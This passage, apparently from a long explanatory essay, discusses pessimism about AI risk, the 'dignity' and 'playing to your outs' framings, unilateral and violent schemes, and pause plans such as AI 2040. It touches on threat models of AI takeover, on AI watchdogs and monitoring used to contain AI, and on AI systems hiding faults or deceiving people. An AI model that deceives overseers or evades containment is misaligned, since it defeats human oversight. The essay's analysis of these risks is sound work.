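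The colleague also said that the largest group among MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their influence on decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low. This pessimism wasn't entirely new, since Soares had reportedly put the chance of adequate safeguards at 5% in 2014, before a more hopeful period in which his estimate of success reached double digits. But the colleague added that MIRI hadn't given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its staff to be pessimistic or to think in terms of dignity. In a survey the colleague had run a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Only two of these answers imply a chance of success below 5%, though five people may not represent the whole staff.

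Nobody established what Yudkowsky meant by "0%". One reader couldn't tell whether he meant something like 0.001 or one in a hundred million. The colleague took it to mean a chance so low that people could make a lot of progress without reaching 10%, but said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. A chance of one in a thousand is about ten bits from even odds, and one in a billion is about thirty. Someone counting bits can treat the next one the same way in both cases, but it adds a million times as much probability in the first, which matters to someone deciding whether to spend her career on the problem.

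### Changing the goal instead of the belief

In *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, Cleo Nardo explains the proposal as a remedy for a common weakness. People ought to do whatever has the best chance of success, even when that chance is small, but many instead lie in bed depressed or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures.

Nardo sees three ways for a person to cope with discouraging odds. She can change her psychology so that poor odds no longer discourage her, which would be ideal but which people have rarely managed. She can change her beliefs and persuade herself that some plan will probably work. Or she can do what Yudkowsky suggests and change her goal from humanity's survival to improving the odds of it. Survival is all or nothing, but any improvement in the odds counts as success at the new goal, even if humanity dies.

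Nardo argues that false hope does more damage than a changed goal because beliefs are connected. Suppose a researcher convinces herself that her project has a 50% chance of making AI safe, when the evidence supports 1%. She will then underrate other people's projects and see less need for a pause, and she may misjudge how AI will develop. If she changes her goal instead, she can still believe the chance is 1% and have a reason to work. Soldiers in a hopeless battle do something similar when they resolve to fight to the last breath without telling themselves that a miracle is coming.

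Making dignity the goal can also mislead people. Nardo compares it to aiming to try instead of aiming to succeed. Someone who aims to try can be satisfied too easily, particularly as nobody can measure how many bits she has added to the log-odds of survival. She may start to count long hours or impressive papers as dignity. Nardo thinks people will drop the mindset if it harms them, but someone who has mistaken effort for progress may not notice the harm.

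### When log-odds and probability disagree

Replacing survival with the log-odds of survival as a goal is harmless if both goals lead to the same actions. They do when a person knows which world she is in and can predict the chance of survival that each action would produce, because log-odds rise whenever probability rises.

The two goals can conflict when she has to average over several worlds. In the earlier example, she has 90% credence in a hopeless world, where the chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% in a medium-risk world, where it is 50%. Project A would add two bits in the hopeless world only, and Project B would add one bit in the medium-risk world only.

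| Measure | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in bits over the two worlds | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Gain in the overall chance of survival | 0.27 points | 1.67 points |
| Gain in the log-odds of that overall chance | 0.08 bits | 0.43 bits |

If she averages the bits gained in each world, Project A looks 18 times as good, but Project B adds six times as much to humanity's chance of survival. She can avoid this mistake by averaging the probabilities first and then converting the result into log-odds, as in the last row. Ranking projects by dignity then always gives the same order as ranking them by probability.

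Gambles within a single world can cause the same problem. Suppose survival has a 1% chance, and a risky project is equally likely to raise it to 10% or cut it to 0.01%. The project raises the overall chance to about 5%, but it lowers the average log-odds by 1.6 bits, because a fall from 1% to 0.01% loses 6.7 bits and a rise from 1% to 10% gains only 3.5. Someone who maximised average log-odds would therefore turn the project down, even though it makes survival about five times as likely. She would also refuse any action that had even a tiny chance of making doom certain, since the log-odds of a zero chance are minus infinity.

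Yudkowsky's definition probably avoids these errors, because he counts doublings of humanity's overall chance of survival. Readers who score projects one at a time are more likely to make them. If a researcher asks only how many doublings her work would add in the world she thinks most likely, she ignores better worlds where the same effort might achieve far more. She can avoid this by choosing her project for its effect on the overall chance of survival, and thinking about dignity only when she needs the motivation to carry it out.

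### Surviving without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, questioned whether survival needs much dignity. In 2023 he put the chance of avoiding AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He called this "success without dignity", and compared society's likely response to AI with a bednet full of holes, which may still protect the person sleeping under it from malaria.

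Karnofsky's story of success has two stages. In the first, companies build AI systems of roughly human ability, which turn out to be fairly easy to align. A model trained mostly on human writing might pick up the idea of doing what its supervisor intends, and a little more training might get it to act on that idea. Companies could also take some obvious precautions, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous and rewarding them only for arguments that hold up when people check them.

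In the second stage, the safe systems greatly outnumber any dangerous ones. The safe systems might find an inexpensive way to align more advanced AI, convince governments to act by demonstrating the danger, or fix enough security flaws to contain even very capable AI.

Each stage could go wrong. AI might pass human level too quickly for the safe systems to be much use. Systems with human abilities might almost inevitably develop ambitious goals of their own, or a few dangerous systems might defeat many safe ones. Karnofsky found all three objections plausible but gave each less than a 50% chance of being right. He was optimistic partly because companies then trained models mainly on text, with very little reinforcement learning. As he expected, this has changed for the worse, and companies now use far more reinforcement learning.

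At a 10% chance of survival, one bit adds 8.2 percentage points, so somebody who agrees with Karnofsky can see that her work matters without measuring it in bits. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely humanity is to survive, and the dignity framing is designed for people who already agree with Yudkowsky.

Karnofsky's argument also suggests that the word "dignity" could mislead people. He thinks small improvements in many areas can help, including public relations, contacts with regulators and a good reputation, and he admits that much of this work is unpleasant. He suspects that some people are drawn to the view that only brilliant research can help because they want to avoid it. In ordinary speech, a noble attempt at the hardest problem sounds more dignified than a year of meetings with officials. By Yudkowsky's definition, the meetings are more dignified if they improve the odds of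 survival more, but a reader who remembers the word and forgets the definition could easily choose the less useful work.

### Whether the framing motivates people

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but objects to its name. "Dying with dignity" makes him think of someone who is peaceful and has stopped fighting, and when he searched the web for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. He would rather compare people working on AI risk to a card player who is losing badly and knows she will usually lose, but keeps looking for a draw that could still win until the game is over. Ladish stays motivated by thinking about how good the future could be, and sees no conflict between that hope and an honest view of the odds.

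Many of the post's first readers had the same reaction. One said that if humanity survived, he didn't want to remember having aimed for dignity, and he doubted that he would fight as hard for it. Another suggested replacing the word with "heroism", which would leave the probabilities unchanged. But one reader said the post had finally convinced him to try to solve alignment. These reactions suggest that the framing suits some people and not others, though commenters may not be typical of readers.

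Critics also worried that the goal would lead people to resign themselves to failure. Yudkowsky's answer is that giving up lowers the odds of survival and is therefore undignified. His own decision to work less hard supports the critics somewhat, but he attributed it to burnout and the flatter curve, and he might have slowed down just as much without the goal.

Experiments on charity offer some evidence that thinking about what they can't achieve makes people less willing to do what they can. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and asked how much they would donate to a hungry child. Students who read about a single child offered 26.5 kronor on average. Those who read about two children, only one of whom would receive the money, offered 20.2, about a quarter less. The researchers call this effect *pseudoinefficacy* because the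 donation does just as much good in both cases.

The students in the second group also didn't know which child they would be helping, so uncertainty might explain the difference. In a later experiment, Västfjäll and colleagues told 543 Americans exactly whom a donation would help, and asked them to rate the "warm glow" they expected from giving, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 for a child shown alone, 50.8 when another child was beyond help, and 47.1 when six were. The total drop is only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

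Bad feelings seem to lower the glow. Abstract shapes shown in place of the six children did not lower it, but unpleasant pictures unrelated to the child did. If this applies to AI researchers, those surrounded by bad news might get less satisfaction from useful work even when the news is unrelated to it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to AI safety. First, most of the experiments measured expected feelings, and only the first asked how much people would give. Research on a related effect has also produced conflicting results. *The elusive power of the individual victim*, for example, found no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Second, the donors could be fairly sure they would help a child, whereas a safety researcher who expects doom will probably save nobody. If she loses heart, she may be reacting correctly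 to her poor chances rather than succumbing to an illusion.

Some of the research that Västfjäll and colleagues review supports Yudkowsky's choice of unit, because it shows that people respond strongly to proportions. In one experiment, people favoured an airport safety measure more when told it would save 98% of 150 lives at risk than when told it would save 150 lives. A researcher might likewise find doubling humanity's chances more encouraging than adding 0.01 percentage points to them, though the experiment didn't involve tiny chances of success.

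Climate research has tested gloomy messages on a much larger scale. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. An intervention that used "doom and gloom" to describe the effects of climate change increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The researchers explained in Scientific American that, on average, it had no effect on belief in climate change or support for climate policies. It reduced policy support among people who started out more sceptical.

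The study also measured effort by letting participants search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. People who had read the gloomy message completed fewer pages than the control group. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile, but they also found that the interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, so participants may just have run out of patience. Writing a letter to a future generation, which isn't a gloomy exercise, also reduced tree planting.

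The contrast between sharing and tree planting should still worry anyone who spreads very high estimates of doom, because a frightening message can be shared widely without making its readers do more. But the participants were members of the public who did a tedious task after spending a few minutes on a message, so the result is weak evidence about professionals who have known the odds for years.

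*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several messages about AI on a similar audience of 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The result is useful to campaigners, but the study compared topics, not levels of hope. People may have ignored the extinction message because they didn't believe it, in which case we could infer little from the result about those who believe it and despair.

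*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people at Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026, an audience that took the danger seriously. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the mean estimate of the risk rose by 6.4 percentage points, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing it should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. So a very pessimistic speaker didn't persuade this audience that the problem was no longer worth addressing. However, the survey had no control group, and Soares was one of the paper's two authors. It also measured what people thought should be a priority, which is much easier to change than how hard they work.

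The most direct comparison of fear and hope is an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixed one, or none. The frightening article raised their estimates of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful article, which described promising efforts to reduce the risk, increased support for regulation the most, partly because it made readers think regulation would work. Yudkowsky's framing can't motivate people that way, because he asks them to keep working while expecting such efforts to fail.

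## Betting on an unlikely way out, and how such bets do harm

Ladish found talk of dignity demotivating and took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. He credits the comparison to Eli Rose, with whom he had discussed Yudkowsky's post. An *out* is an unlikely development that would let the losing side win, such as drawing a particular card. A player who is *playing to her outs* works out which developments could still save her, then plays as if one of them will happen.

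*Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), a guide from Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Magic: The Gathering, describes a professional tournament match in which Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew a spell that could either kill Ruel's best creature or damage Ruel himself. He aimed it at Ruel, because the sensible-looking choice of killing the creature would only have delayed defeat by a few turns. To win, he then needed to draw a card that dealt the last three points of damage, and he did.

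According to the guide, playing to an out "costs you nothing", because if the card doesn't come, the player loses however she plays. Suppose the card has a 5% chance of coming. If it comes, she wins 70% of the time if she has prepared for it and 30% if she hasn't. Preparing therefore raises her overall chance of winning from 1.5% to 3.5%.

But this assumes she cannot win without the card. If ordinary play would also win 3% of the games in which the card never comes, it would win 4.35% of games in total. Playing to the out gives up those extra wins, so it would now be a mistake. A commenter on Ladish's post similarly argued that if one of your outs is that the next few turns will go better than you fear, you should usually just make good moves. In AI safety, the equivalent would be that alignment turns out to be easier than the pessimists think.

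### Outs that nobody has found yet

Ladish says playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them, for example by searching for new alignment methods, finding very talented researchers, or working on policies that would slow the race. He doesn't tell people to pick one clever scheme and wait for it to work.

The main objection in the comments was that a Magic player can often work out what her outs are, while people facing AI can't. One commenter wanted the advice to come with warnings that an apparent out may not be one and that the outs you know about may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. For example, she might see gaining time as an out and find a drastic way to do it. Her plan could look rational to her because she had assumed, perhaps without noticing, that there was no other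 way to survive.

Another commenter doubted that the advice would work for a large group, because a hundred people who each bet on a different way out, without shared leadership, would often get in each other's way. A third compared the most promising work to tidying up a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are. Such work makes many possible repairs easier and doesn't depend on guessing the right one.

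Ladish accepted that finding outs is hard, but thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that they had lost motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said every plan would fail. The objection is a good reason not to commit everything to one supposed out, but a much weaker reason not to look for outs, since people who don't know what could save them have a lot to gain from learning it.

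### Assuming a hopeful world

In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky anticipates someone who has a scheme for saving the world and hears strong arguments that it can't work. She reasons that if the arguments are right, everyone will die anyway, so she may as well assume they are wrong. She says her work has value only in the worlds where the scheme succeeds.

Yudkowsky's practical objection is that people do this repeatedly, assuming away each new discouraging fact for the same reason, usually without keeping count. Suppose a researcher assumes that AI systems will stay honest as they become more capable, that the leading company will be careful, that its rivals will hold back, that governments won't interfere, and that there are ten years left. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

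If a scheme relied on only the first assumption and added 50 percentage points to the chance of survival whenever that assumption held, it would add ten points overall, which is excellent. If it needed all five assumptions to hold, it would add 0.016 points, and a dull project that added 0.02 points in the world she expects would be better. Yudkowsky says that if there were an argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once.

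Like Soares, who concentrates on worlds where Earth only looks beyond saving, the researcher ignores worlds in which nothing anybody does can change the outcome. That is safe, because those worlds affect every project's score equally. But she also ignores worlds in which her scheme fails and some other project could have helped. She can justify her choice only by giving those worlds their proper weight and comparing the projects' totals.

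She has probably also overestimated the scheme's chance of working in the world she has assumed. Yudkowsky thinks that in a new and complicated field, an idea that seems to have a 40% chance of working has essentially none, and that even one that looked certain to him might have about 50%. These figures are his impressions, and he gives no record of past predictions to support them. Still, it is reasonable to lower the estimate, because a person can only account for the obstacles she has thought of.

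He also argues that if humanity survives, it will probably not be because somebody bet on an improbable assumption and got lucky. He expects that in most worlds where people survive, they accepted how bad their situation was and kept improving their chances, so that when something unexpectedly went well, they had the resources and judgement to use it. Nobody can test this claim. But if many different pieces of good luck are possible, the one that arrives is unlikely to be the one a particular scheme needs, so it is better to build skills and resources that would be useful after several of them.

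### Preparing for an out without believing in it

Wizards of the Coast's guide tells the losing player to pretend that she will definitely draw the card she needs. This is harmless in a card game because the pretence affects only how she plays that game, and she still knows the odds. In a career, the same pretence carries the risk that Nardo saw in false hope, because one belief affects many decisions.

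Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that a major AI company will give outsiders full access to its models. She could spend six months designing tests for deception in case this happens. If it doesn't, she has lost six months. A colleague who has convinced himself that access is coming might design the same tests, but he might also abandon his other project and tell a funder that nobody else needs to work on the problem.

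Ladish makes a related distinction between assuming a "comfortable improbability" and working on something that has to go right for humanity to survive. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and can survive only if at least one leading company takes safety seriously. A project that doubles the chance of that, with everything else unchanged, raises the chance of survival to 2%. A second project develops a method that is useful only if AI systems never try to deceive people, which is true in a tenth of the cases where humanity survives. Doubling the chance of survival in those cases adds only 0.1 percentage points. Both projects may well fail, but the first adds more because it would help in every case where survival is possible.

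Ladish and Yudkowsky agree about nearly all of this, and Ladish calls their strategies "identical". Both want to maximise the log-odds of survival, want people to face the real odds, and reject violent schemes. They disagree about which way of thinking will lead people to follow the strategy. One commenter guessed that Yudkowsky chose the word "dignity" because it suggests caution, whereas "playing to your outs" suggests recklessness.

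### Why a losing side takes risks

Wizards of the Coast's guide also advises losing players to complicate the game and winning players to simplify it. The losing player wants more *variance*, meaning a wider spread of possible results. She will probably lose if she plays normally, so she gains from anything that makes an unusual result more likely.

Suppose the final difference in score follows a bell curve, and a player expects to finish two standard deviations behind. Her chance of winning is 2.3%. If she plays in a way that doubles the standard deviation, she will expect to finish only one new standard deviation behind, and her chance rises to 16%. Her opponent's chance falls from 98% to 84%, so he should keep the game simple. Her bolder play can be worthwhile even if it lowers her expected score, as long as it doesn't double her expected deficit. If the players were level, a wider spread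 would leave each with a 50% chance.

The same reasoning applies to Christiano's model, in which humanity survives if alignment research reaches an unknown threshold. If the chance of survival is 1%, doubling the spread of possible results raises that chance to 9%. Somebody who expects doom might therefore favour unusual research over safe and predictable work, and this is a sensible use of the argument. If an unusual project fails, the loss is usually some money and a few years of somebody's time.

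The argument is much more dangerous when someone uses it to defend drastic action. A card player can see the score, but a p(doom) of 99% is an estimate that may be badly wrong. If the true chance of survival is 80%, doubling the spread of possible outcomes cuts it to 67%. Disruption is also unlikely to widen the spread alone. When many parts have to work together, upsetting them usually makes the average outcome worse too.

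A terrible scheme can lower the chance of survival by at most one percentage point if that chance is 1%, but by up to 50 points if it is 50%. Suppose somebody has 90% credence that the chance of survival is 1%, and 10% credence that it is 50%. She is considering a scheme that would raise the chance by one point in the first case and lower it by 20 in the second, perhaps because it would destroy the trust between companies and governments that an agreement would need.

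| Chance of doom | Credence | Effect of the scheme on survival | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | +1 point | +0.9 points |
| 50% | 10% | −20 points | −2.0 points |
| Overall, 94.1% | 100% | | −1.1 points |

The scheme would do more harm than good overall, even though it would double the chance of survival in the world she considers nine times as likely as the other. She would need to be more than 95.2% sure of the gloomier estimate for the scheme to raise her overall chance of survival. Without the scheme, that chance is 5.9%, and five of those 5.9 percentage points come from the possibility that things are better than she thinks. People who say they have nothing to lose usually overlook that possibility.

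Someone who averaged bits over the two worlds would miss the harm, because the scheme gains about 0.8 bits on average.

### When the most hopeful person acts for everyone

One person or a small group could carry out most drastic schemes. Suppose ten people independently discover the scheme in the last example, and none of them knows that it would lower the chance of survival by 1.1 points. Each estimates its effect, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Each then has a 16% chance of concluding that the scheme would help. If everyone who concludes this goes ahead, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will.

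Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When several people can each take an action alone, the person with the most favourable view of it decides for everyone. Even if they all mean well and their average opinion is quite accurate, the scheme can go ahead because the others can't stop the person who overestimates it most.

The person most hopeful about a drastic AI safety scheme may also be the most pessimistic about everything else. Someone certain that the chance of survival is only 1% will think the scheme can lower it by at most one percentage point, while someone who puts the chance at 50% will see much more to lose. A group is therefore more likely to include someone who wants to gamble if some of its members are sure of doom.

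The simplest remedy is for people to share their estimates before anyone acts. If the ten agreed to follow their average, its standard error would be about 0.35 points, and they would go ahead with the harmful scheme less than 0.1% of the time. This assumes their errors are independent. Ten friends who have read the same essays may all be wrong for the same reason, so it helps to ask people outside the group.

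Giving everyone a veto would go too far. If the scheme would really *add* 1.1 points, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of the ten people blocked it. A person who has thought of a drastic plan should ask why others who could have tried it have not. Sometimes nobody else has thought of it, but often others have and saw a problem that she missed.

### Breaking rules out of desperation

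Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2022 post thought near-certain doom called for strategies that people had earlier rejected as too risky or unethical. One wrote that a cornered rat should always fight. Another objected that when such strategies fail, they destroy the possible worlds where there was still hope. A reader said he would break moral rules to improve the odds by about one in 100,000, because results are what count. Others replied that most people misjudge effects that small, and even tend to be wrong about whether they help or harm.

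Yudkowsky gives the example of robbing a bank to give money to the poor. Some people think only of the money reaching the poor. Others immediately think of the risk of getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, the damage to the robber's cause, and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. He advises the first group not to rely on calculations of consequences at all, but to trust their ordinary sense of right and wrong, which already takes many of these effects into account.

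A critic replied that appeals to hidden consequences can be a convenient excuse, because someone who dislikes breaking rules can keep listing indirect harms until they outweigh the benefits, then stop looking. This is a fair warning, and people who want to act can make the same mistake by ignoring the harms. But wrongly rejecting a drastic scheme usually does less damage than wrongly carrying it out, because a person can often reconsider a rejected scheme but may never regain the trust they lose by acting on it.

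A rule against desperate schemes can be useful even if breaking it would occasionally help. Suppose that one in fifty of the schemes that look promising to their inventors would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Each of the others would lower it by 0.05 points, because fewer people would trust or work with anyone worried about AI. On average, carrying out such a scheme would lower the chance of survival by about 0.03 points. Inventors need the rule because each believes her own scheme is one of the few that would help, whether or not it is.

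This argument covers the consequences, and many people would add that killing or defrauding someone is wrong whatever the odds. But the argument gives a reason to obey the usual rules even to people who think that extreme stakes suspend them.

Ladish also says that most violent plans are foolish and unlikely to work, and that playing to your outs doesn't excuse them. Some commenters thought the warning was too weak. One pointed out that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a message that helps most readers could still do net harm if it pushed a few of them toward destructive plans. In reply, someone suggested that people drawn to such plans are usually bad at carrying them out, and mentioned the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example isn't very reassuring, since Aum killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway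 in 1995.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the authorities believe he travelled there to kill Altman. They say he then went to the company's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police reported finding kerosene and a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors.

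The Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home damaged a gate but hurt nobody (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Court documents link the attack to beliefs about doom. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes a reference in the documents to "our impending extinction".

The man faces federal charges and a state charge of attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

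Two days after the fire, a car stopped in front of the same house, and a passenger appeared to fire a shot at the house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* describes this as a separate incident and mentions no link to fears about AI.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the firebombing and said the suspect was not one of its activists. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), the group said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. The group banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as part of the normal procedure, but stopped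 on realising that investigators might need them.

One case can't show that high estimates of doom cause violence, especially if the suspect was psychotic. Yudkowsky had considered the danger that frank talk would drive some people to desperate acts, and decided that silence would be worse. PauseAI drew a similar conclusion, warning that worried people with no peaceful way to act are more likely to act alone.

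If the allegations are true, the attack was also a bad bet by the attacker's own standards. A pessimist who blames the race between companies should expect OpenAI to replace a murdered chief executive and its rivals to carry on. But the attack immediately harmed peaceful campaigners. Within two days, The Decoder had described the suspect as apparently a follower of PauseAI, and the group was having to explain that he had little to do with it.

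## Pausing AI development as a long shot

Peaceful campaigners such as PauseAI want every developer to stop at once, which no attack on one company could achieve. A *pause* is a halt or slowdown of the most advanced AI development, enforced by a company, a state or a treaty. Few people expect a worldwide pause soon, but it may still be the best bet for someone who thinks alignment is solvable and nobody will solve it in time.

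Suppose researchers need 20 more years to learn how to align superintelligent AI, but companies will build it in four. If each doubling of the number of researchers cut the time needed by a quarter, the field would have to grow almost fiftyfold to finish in four years. A treaty that delayed companies by 16 years would give existing researchers the 20 years they need.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, thinks a pause of a few months would be far too short. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, he expects that developers will need to stop several times to rethink their methods, because trial and error won't reveal faults that an AI system hides. He doubts that even ten years would be enough for human researchers alone, though a few years might be if a huge number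 of trustworthy AI systems helped them. Overall, he thinks people won't solve the problem in time.

### MIRI's turn from research to politics

MIRI spent most of its history on the mathematics of alignment. In January 2024 it announced new priorities, with policy first, public communication second and research third. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the AI race. Later that year MIRI made it its goal to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

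Yudkowsky and Soares took the case for a pause to the general public in their 2025 book. They suggested that nobody should own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI's researchers also drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement*, in which the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI. Members would track chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty easier to evade. People could keep using existing AI products. The drafters admitted that the political will for such a treaty didn't yet exist, so MIRI was trying to create a way to avert catastrophe rather than waiting for one.

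### Plan A, step by step

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slowdown year by year. The group had become known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in extinction or a permanent concentration of power. The new scenario follows Plan A, which is what the group thinks governments should do, and the group stresses that the scenario isn't a prediction. In it, a deal delays companies from building superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than they would have without one.

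The US president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. China also worries about losing control of AI, and it is behind, so it gains from an agreement that stops the US from extending its lead. Neither country trusts the other, so inspectors have to be able to check every term.

The two governments begin with chips, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them and only a few factories make them. In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than about $100 million worth of AI chips declare their holdings. Within a year, everyone else who owns more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power does the same. Inspectors can't trace about 1% of chip sales. Satellite images reveal where half of those chips are, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest.

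Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who helped with the scenario, says inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

During this first stage, all new training stops for about six months. People can still use existing models, and each country fits devices to the other's data centres to check that nobody is training new ones.

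Training resumes in 2030, in data centres that foreign inspectors audit. Companies must publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that outside scientists can object to dangerous methods. The finished models stay private, because a secret project could misuse them, and so do customers' conversations. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that companies would serve customers from separate data centres, where slow connections between the chips would make training very inefficient. The first checking devices would cost less than $10 billion, according to 80,000 Hours, and would add at most about 1% to the price of each new data centre.

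Governments then set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together. They let companies use more chips but hold back new algorithms, because they can't make people forget an algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the ceiling stops rising. The AI systems then work on alignment while guards, monitoring by rival AI systems and slow outside connections keep them contained. Regulators allow a careful move to superintelligence in 2040, once they are confident that alignment works.

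The deal might break down before then, and by that time the world would have many more chips to race with. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as many chips would make AI research about three times as fast. To prevent a faster race, each country would hold switches that could destroy the other's new data centres. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country could easily seize the other's data centres, and the owners would rather destroy their chips than lose them to a rival.

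### Plan S, the longer stop

The scenario also sketches Plan S, for "shut it all down", which is closer to MIRI's proposals. Governments halt progress at the frontier for at least several years and ban research into better algorithms. People keep using the models they already have. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows to a tenth of its former speed or less.

*AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S, a pause on AI development, and says it might even be better than its own Plan A. Plan S is simpler, so well-meaning regulators with little expertise would be less likely to get it wrong. But *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the paper's main objection, that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after about thirty years. If AI had not advanced during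 the pause, researchers would have had no better systems to study, and the race would resume with less progress on alignment than under Plan A.

Plan S looks better to someone who thinks a deal would last and doubts that more capable AI would help safety research enough to justify the danger. Plan A looks better to someone who expects the deal to fail and thinks AI of roughly human ability is controllable and useful.

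One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that governments could make the collapse of Plan S much less dangerous by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories. The reader thought that if the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another deal.

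In reply, a member of the group said this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. He worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would give a country a much bigger advantage if nobody else had many. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find the project. If so, the fact that treaties don't last is a weaker argument against a long stop, because countries couldn't restart the race as soon as a treaty failed.

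### What a small chance of a pause is worth

A campaigner who makes a pause more likely can estimate the good she does with

value = rise in the chance of a pause × fall in the risk of doom if the pause happens.

If a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 7%, the two ends of Greenblatt's original scale, then raising the chance of such a pause by 0.1 percentage points would raise the chance of survival by 0.068 percentage points (0.001 × 68). With eight billion people alive, that would save about 5.4 million lives in expectation.

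In one of the models described earlier, an extra safety researcher in a field of 1,100 raised the chance of survival by 16 in a million. A campaigner would match her by raising the chance of a pause by 24 in a million. In a version of the model where the technical problem is nearly hopeless, the researcher added only 0.16 in a million, and a campaigner would match her by raising the chance of a pause by 0.24 in a million. The harder alignment looks, the less a campaigner has to achieve to do more good than a researcher. This supports MIRI's change of strategy, though nobody has measured how much one campaigner changes the chance of a treaty.

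The comparison also assumes that a ten-year pause would work. Someone who thinks alignment would still be hopeless afterwards needs an indefinite pause, or one that gives humanity time for something else, such as making people more intelligent.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2040*, estimated the risk of takeover by misaligned AI under each plan if a government attempted it starting in early 2029. Hamamoto reports these estimates and the range of probabilities that five of the *AI 2040* authors gave for each plan happening.

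| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and use the time for safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company gives up part of its lead | about 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
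| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

By Lifland's estimates, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 4.7 percentage points. He isn't confident in the exact figures, only that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 90%, and none of the authors puts it above 30% under Plan A, so by his estimates the same change adds at least 6 percentage points. He is the most pessimistic of the group about a race and has one of the strongest reasons to want a pause.

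### Pauses that fail

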